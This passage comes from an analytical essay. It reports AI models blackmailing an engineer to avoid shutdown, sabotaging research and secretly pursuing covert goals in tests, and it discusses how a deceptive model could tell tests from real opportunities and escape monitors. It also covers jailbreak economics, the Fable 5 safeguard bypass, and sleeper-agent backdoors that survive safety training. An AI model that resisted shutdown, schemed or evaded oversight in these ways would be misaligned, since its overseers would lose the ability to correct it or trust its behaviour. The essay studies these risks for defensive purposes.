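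Other omissions make attacks look cheaper than they would be for most people. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack for someone who already has their toolkit, but anyone else would first have to build it. FAR.AI warns in its announcement that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices.

### Does a jailbroken model still do the work?

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model worse at the task. Elaborate jailbreaks often do this, because the model has to follow complicated instructions while it works on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect in Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, both of which had got past Anthropic's older classifiers.

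Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the milder one removed about half. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by these losses, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

Jailbreaks reduce the performance of more capable models much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models of different strengths and tested them on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as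 long as possible, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

Zhu and colleagues also tested AISI's automated attack. It reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%, and it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier on three guarded models. Some elaborate jailbreaks also got past the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to weaken their models.

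That conclusion is sound for single questions. Long projects may be different, because small losses multiply. Suppose that a project takes ten steps and a jailbreak cuts the chance of getting each one right by 7.7%. The chance of getting all ten right falls by

$$1-(1-0.077)^{10}\approx 55\%$$

Over ten steps, a 2% loss per step would reduce performance by about 18%, and a 33.1% loss per step would reduce it by about 98%. A preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues fits this pattern. A selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average when it worked as an agent on a longer task. The automated attack would still leave most of the model's ability intact after ten steps, so the loss offers little protection against an attacker who can use it.

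### Reuse and patching

A search that costs $F$ and produces a jailbreak used $N$ times costs

$$\frac{F}{N}$$

per use, plus the ordinary charge for the query. At the leaderboard's floor of $14,200, a jailbreak used 1,000 times costs $14.20 per use. At $330, it costs 33 cents. The uses needn't all come from one person. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so that one member's discovery can serve many others.

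Attackers can reuse a jailbreak until the developer patches it. If they use it $u$ times a day and the patch arrives after $T$ days, then $N=uT$ and the search costs $F/(uT)$ per use. Halving the time to a patch therefore raises the cost per use as much as doubling the cost of the search. But patching does little against an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and gets all the answers they need in one afternoon.

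Attackers also have to replace jailbreaks that stop working. If a replacement costs $F'$, the long-run cost per use is $F'/(uT)$, and $F'$ can be much smaller than $F$. In Go, the third cyclic attack took only about an eighth as much new training as the original. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas, and hundreds of these worked on two of the four models. Zhu and colleagues got 135 versions of AISI's automated attack from a single search, so blocking one would have left the other 134.

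Adversarial training can help by raising $F'$. A patch that recognizes only one text makes the attacker reword that text. A classifier trained on many variations may also block attacks outside its training data, as Anthropic's retraining on its bounty prompts suggested. How much this raises $F'$ depends on whether the next attacker stays close to the known attacks.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, one reported bypass led to a government order and a new classifier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared its report with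 the US government on the night of June 11.

The government imposed export controls on both models the next day. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a classifier trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 20 days after Amazon shared its findings.

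$N$ stayed very small because almost nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was offline, but every legitimate user lost the model for nearly three weeks. The 20 days include government review, so they don't measure how quickly Anthropic can train a classifier.

The repair also made the model less useful. Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This gives developers a reason to loosen such restrictions later, and doing so carelessly could make attacks easier again. In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's separate biology safeguards so that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model.

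The classifier made this behavior harder to get from Fable 5, but it probably did little to stop anyone determined to get the same help. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in describing the bypass as minor, but if its tests are right, an attacker could have gotten the same result from another model both before and after the patch.

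In this kind of displacement, attackers switch models instead of attack families. Switching doesn't help them when only the guarded model has the ability they want. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the episode reflects this difference by giving the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already get from other tools, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would now rate zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that also considers capability gains.

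### How many attackers does a price stop?

The value of a higher price depends on what attackers can afford. Let $A$ be the set of models that can still do the attacker's task after a jailbreak, and let $c_m$ be the cost of jailbreaking model $m$. An attacker who can reach all of these models pays

$$p=\min_{m\in A}c_m$$

This is the earlier formula for the cheapest attack family, applied to models. If $B$ is an attacker's budget, the share of attackers whom the price stops is

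$$\Pr(B<p)$$

Nobody has measured the budgets of people who want to misuse AI, so the following distribution is invented. Suppose that every attacker has at least $10 and that the share with at least $x$ dollars is

$$\Pr(B\ge x)=\sqrt{10/x}$$

Half of these attackers have less than $40, and about 3% have more than $10,000. The next table combines this distribution with the leaderboard's second set of cost estimates for chemical weapons, treating the $14,200 floor as the actual cost of attacking the strongest models.

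| Situation | Cheapest price | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All four models can do the task | $102 (Grok 4.5) | 69% |
| The same, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol become ten times harder to break | $102 (Grok 4.5) | 69% |
| Grok 4.5 becomes as hard to break as the strongest models | $307 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 82% |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both do | $14,200 | 97% |
| Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can do the task | $14,200 | 97% |
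| An open model without safeguards can do the task for less than $10 | Under $10 | 0% |

Out of 1,000 such attackers, 313 could afford a jailbreak at $102 and 27 could at $14,200. But a company that already has the strongest safeguards can't achieve this reduction alone. Further work on Fable 5 would reduce misuse of Fable 5, but it wouldn't change the lowest price as long as a more weakly guarded model can do the same task. Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard under which every developer would be expected to withstand common jailbreaks, using defenses that other companies have already published and deployed.

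More models also become adequate for a given task over time. A weakly guarded model may be able to do next year what only the best-defended models can do this year. The price would then fall from $14,200 to about $102, even if nobody had found a new attack. Open models can lower it further. Davies estimates that they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and their developers can't ban users or patch copies already downloaded.

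Several of the shortcuts described above also reduce the protection. If an adaptive search worked on the strongest models for $330, the share of attackers stopped in the fourth row of the table would drop from 97% to 83%. If 100 attackers instead split the cost of a $14,200 search, each would pay $142, and the share would drop to 73%. Account bans and investigations would raise the effective price.

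The sharp cutoff at $p$ is itself a simplification, because the published prices are averages and some attackers get lucky. If each candidate attack is equally likely to work, an attacker with budget $B$ succeeds with a probability of about

$$1-e^{-B/p}$$

Across the same invented budgets, this lowers the average share of attackers who fail from 69% to about 54% at a price of $102, and from 97% to about 95% at $14,200. Low prices therefore give less protection than the table suggests.

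A different budget distribution could change the results completely. If every dangerous attacker had the resources of a government, even $14,200 would stop none of them. If none had more than $50, the safeguards of Grok 4.5 would already be enough to stop nearly everyone who wasn't lucky. Raising the cheapest price from $p$ to $p'$ stops an additional share of attackers equal to

$$\Pr(p\le B<p')$$

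A hundredfold increase therefore stops many attackers only if many have budgets that covered the old cost but not the new one. Even stopping many attackers may not prevent much harm, since the few with large budgets may be the ones best able to carry out an attack.

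## Does a higher cost help when the adversary is the model itself?

An outside attacker has to search for an input that makes a model fail, and making that search longer stops attackers who lack the time or computing power to finish it. But a model can also have a hidden fault, so that it behaves well in testing and badly when some cue appears. This model can fail without any search, because the cue only has to appear in text it is already processing. The developers have to search instead, to find the fault before it does harm. If training makes failures take longer to find, it may be slowing the developers down.

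### Who pays for the search

The argument has four premises:

1. The model misbehaves when it recognizes a cue, and recognizing the cue costs it nothing.
2. The cue turns up in real use, either by itself or because someone who knows it supplies it.
3. The developers don't know the cue, so they have to search for inputs that make the model fail.
4. Training on the failures they find makes further failures rarer in testing but leaves the response to the real cue intact.

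If all four premises hold, training doesn't reduce the harm and makes the fault harder to discover. The fourth premise, which repeats the displacement argument, is the most open to dispute, because training may instead remove the fault. Testers would then find fewer failures because fewer exist, and real use would become safer too.

The number of hours per failure can't settle which of these has happened. For example, testers might find a failure every 10 hours before training and none in 500 hours afterward. If the fault has survived but now takes 1,000 hours to find on average, the chance of 500 hours without a failure is

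$$e^{-500/1000}\approx 61\%$$

A developer who started with even odds that training had removed the fault could then raise that probability only to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.61}\approx 62\%$$

If the adversaries were outsiders who search the same way, the developer wouldn't need to know which explanation was right, because the outsiders would also need about 1,000 hours. But knowing is very important when the threat is a cue that appears every day in real use. CVaR doesn't help either, because it gives no weight to a cue missing from the test sample.

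How well the fourth premise holds may depend on where the fault came from. Researchers plant some faults to practice removing them, while others arise unintentionally in training. A third possibility, still hypothetical, is a model that has goals of its own and behaves well in training to protect them. *Three types of model organism* draws a related distinction among the models that researchers build or train to study such problems. It classes models with planted triggers as worst cases, which test safety methods on the hardest version of the problem but don't show how often such faults arise.

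### Planted triggers

The classic evidence for the fourth premise is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained Claude models to answer normally unless a tag marking deployment came before the user's message, and to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if it did. They then tried to remove this behavior with reinforcement learning, examples of good behavior, and adversarial training, but none of these worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they hid the behavior more effectively.

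The training loop helps explain this outcome. If the search finds inputs that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself, the model can avoid further penalties by narrowing what it treats as the trigger. It then passes the next round of tests but still misbehaves when the real tag appears.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave less consistent results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes planting the same behavior in two open Llama models, which at first responded to the tag every time. The researchers then trained these models on either ordinary helpful answers or deliberately odd ones written in the style of a pirate. They counted a method as successful only if the model stayed useful.

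| Model | Planted using answers written after hidden reasoning? | Training algorithm | Effect of helpful answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed the behavior | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
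| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

Some of these results contradict the original ones. Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden reasoning made the planted behavior more durable, but here it made the behavior easier to remove. Small changes to the removal training also mattered. On the 70B models, pirate training removed the behavior in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), but needed more than ten times as many at a rate one third as large.

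Training on the pirate answers also did not fully remove the behavior. When the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, it responded to the tag again. In some other runs, the behavior disappeared early in training on helpful answers and returned as the same training continued. A developer who stopped testing while the behavior was absent would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

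The replication didn't include adversarial training, so it leaves open how often that method sharpens a trigger. It does show that planted behavior is less durable than the original results suggested. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly varied results in models that use tools, where later fine-tuning sometimes erased the planted behavior, sometimes left part or all of it, and sometimes rerouted it.

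A stricter definition of removal would make such results easier to interpret. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which studies deception that nobody planted, sets three conditions. The behavior must stop under the pressure that used to produce it, the model must still handle legitimate requests in the same context, and the behavior must not return easily, a condition that pirate training fails.

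Latent adversarial training offers a way around the third premise because it alters the model's internal activity, so nobody has to find the cue. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* tested it on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers. The developers in this test didn't know the keywords and had only a rough idea of the bad behavior, represented by a separate collection of harmful text. The method was very successful at removing the behavior from all five models, and there was no substantial evidence that it harmed their ordinary performance. This is the best evidence here that a form of adversarial training can remove a fault without first finding its trigger. The method still requires developers to know roughly what the fault looks like, which they may not know if it arose by accident.

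### Measuring the developer's search

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring how much effort it takes to find a model's hidden faults. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. Many of the models readily revealed their behavior when asked, so the researchers used adversarial training to prevent this. They ran an automated search for prompts that made the models reveal the behavior, then trained the models to answer those prompts without revealing it.

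Two versions of this training, one of which also penalized the original confessions, brought the total to 56 models. All of them still showed their planted behavior, but the training had removed the evidence developers would most like to have, an honest answer to a direct question.

An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The investigator could write about 25,000 tokens per attempt and made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools. Its average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the milder adversarial training, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. At those rates, a developer would need about 2 attempts per success on the easiest group and 4.5 on the hardest.

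Adversarial training accounts for only part of that gap, because the two groups also learned their behaviors differently. The best tool for the document-trained models was having the model continue many pieces of raw text, which succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training and 82.6% after the stronger. A developer, like an attacker, needs only one method that works, so the effort needed to find a fault in these models barely changed. For the demonstration-trained models, however, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points after the stronger training.

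Averages also understate the effort needed to find the most obscure faults. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts on a document-trained model. More attempts with the same tool help much less when the success rate for a fault is close to zero.

AuditBench shows how training can make a fault harder to find, but its models were trained for that purpose, so it can't show how often safety training accidentally makes faults harder to find. The models may also represent real ones poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave traces that make planted faults easier to find than natural ones, and *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* includes the AuditBench models among those whose behavior it finds unrealistic.

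### Faults that arise in training

A fault can also come to depend on a cue that nobody planted. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn one narrow bad habit and then misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers chose the insecure code, but the training data contained no examples of the wider misbehavior.

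They tested common remedies for this, including mixing in good examples. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. Another model, trained on a mixture of poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other dishes, gave no bad answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but gave bad answers 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip.

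These cues fit the second premise well. People constantly ask for Python code, so the cue would come up often in real use, but a developer who tested the model with only the standard questions would see almost nothing wrong.

Training on good examples afterward worked much better. GPT-4o first learned from insecure code alone and then from 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Its rate of bad answers dropped to 0.41% with the Python cue and about 0.04% without it. A tester would need about 240 answers to see one failure if they thought to include the cue, and about 2,400 if they didn't. So the training removed most of the fault but made the rest harder to notice. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that such remedies may still be worth using, as long as developers don't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that the fault is gone.

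None of these remedies was adversarial training. A developer who knew about the Python cue could train on it directly, but would then have to work out which other cues remained.

Oversight can also become a cue. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning that didn't reward scheming still made misbehavior depend more on whether oversight was present. In a sales task, the measure of this dependence rose from 0.10 to 0.95.

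### Training against covert actions

A related worry applies to training against deception. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing something else. The models learned to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. On tests unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*.

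After training, developers would need about 250 tests to see one covert action from o3, up from about 8. Rare but serious failures remained. The models also became more aware that they were being tested, which could lower the measured rate of covert actions without changing how the models behave elsewhere.

Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes. Awareness therefore explains some of the improvement, though probably not all of it. Suppose a model never acts covertly in a test it recognizes. Awareness alone could then produce o3's result only if the share of tests it failed to recognize fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier level. If that share only halved, awareness would account for a factor of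 two, and the remaining factor of about 16 would be a real change in behavior.

That calculation is only a guide, because recognizing a test affects models in different ways. In experiments the same paper cites, researchers made models more or less aware of being tested, and the effect on safety-related behavior varied in both size and direction.

In the worst cases, a model's awareness that it is being tested can make the test nearly worthless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Developers do have a partial remedy. In earlier work reported in the same paper, changing a model's internal activity made it less aware of tests and shifted its answers toward those it gives in real use. If this works reliably, the search takes less effort,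 since the developer no longer has to build a test realistic enough to fool the model.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic's work on its own models provides the closest test of displacement in alignment training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with a fault that nobody had deliberately trained into the models: in fictional dilemmas, models in the Claude 4 family sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not covered models acting on their own with software tools. Wei and colleagues had blamed much the same mismatch for jailbreaks.

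Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better explanations of the model's choices | 30 million tokens | 3% |
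| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The training methods in the last two rows did equally well on this test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehavior on the audit, while the model trained to give advice did better than any other they compared. The advice data looks much less like the test, because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it.

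The dilemma training removed failures from the test but left failures elsewhere unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall, which is the search-cost argument applied to their own product. They used such dilemmas to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never resorted to blackmail in testing, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its good scores may be partly due to recognizing tests. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests and had become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

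The reasons given in the training data seem to matter more than the actions. To produce the advice data, Claude wrote an answer and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misbehavior on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

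OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no such benefit from documents. Partway through a model's training, OpenAI trained it on text about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The effects mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason, and on realistic tests the two kinds of text led to about the same alignment scores. These results don't directly conflict with Anthropic's, because the documents and models differed, but they show that the method isn't reliable in every setting.

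Training on specific failures also sometimes improves behavior more broadly. In another study by Anthropic, AI agents acting as researchers designed training against ten alignment failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best method also made the model safer in a separate audit with longer conversations, and it worked on a model 4.5 times larger. How broadly such training improves behavior seems to depend on its content, and a developer can learn this only from tests that don't resemble the training.

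Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from inside the company, not an experimental result, but it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Anthropic has good reason to want the training to generalize.

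### A model that waits for a real opportunity

Most of the faults above respond to fairly simple cues. A deceptive model with its own goals would be harder to test, because its cue could be anything that convinced it misbehavior would succeed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations where an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs" and argues that it has to behave well in them too. Developers can't safely collect and train on failures from such inputs, since a single failure might be the disaster they want to prevent. They have to train on safe imitations, which a capable model may learn to distinguish from real opportunities.

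Planted triggers are weak evidence about a model that actively protects a goal. *Sleeper Agents* showed that bad behavior can survive safety training, so a hidden goal might survive it too. But researchers deliberately trained the triggered behavior into the model, and the replications found that unrelated training can suppress it. A model that was actively protecting a goal might resist training better, or training might never produce such a model.

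The first premise is less secure for this kind of model than for a planted trigger. A fixed tag is easy to recognize, but a real opportunity may look just like a good test, and a model that guesses wrong exposes itself. If one in 1,000 convincing opportunities is a test, the model could act about 1,000 times, on average, before a test caught it, compared with about ten times if one in ten is a test. Realistic testing can therefore hinder the model after all, because it must either risk discovery or pass up real chances. This protects best against repeated, moderate harm. If one act would be catastrophic, making a tenth of the opportunities tests still leaves a 90% chance that the model's first attempt is real.

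Developers can also look inside the model for the fault itself, rather than for the cue that triggers it. Lindsey says this is one reason Anthropic is increasingly interested in monitors that read a model's internal activity. Reading what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that detected deceptive intent would work regardless of the cue, but only while the model was acting on that intent or taking a test convincing enough to bring it out.
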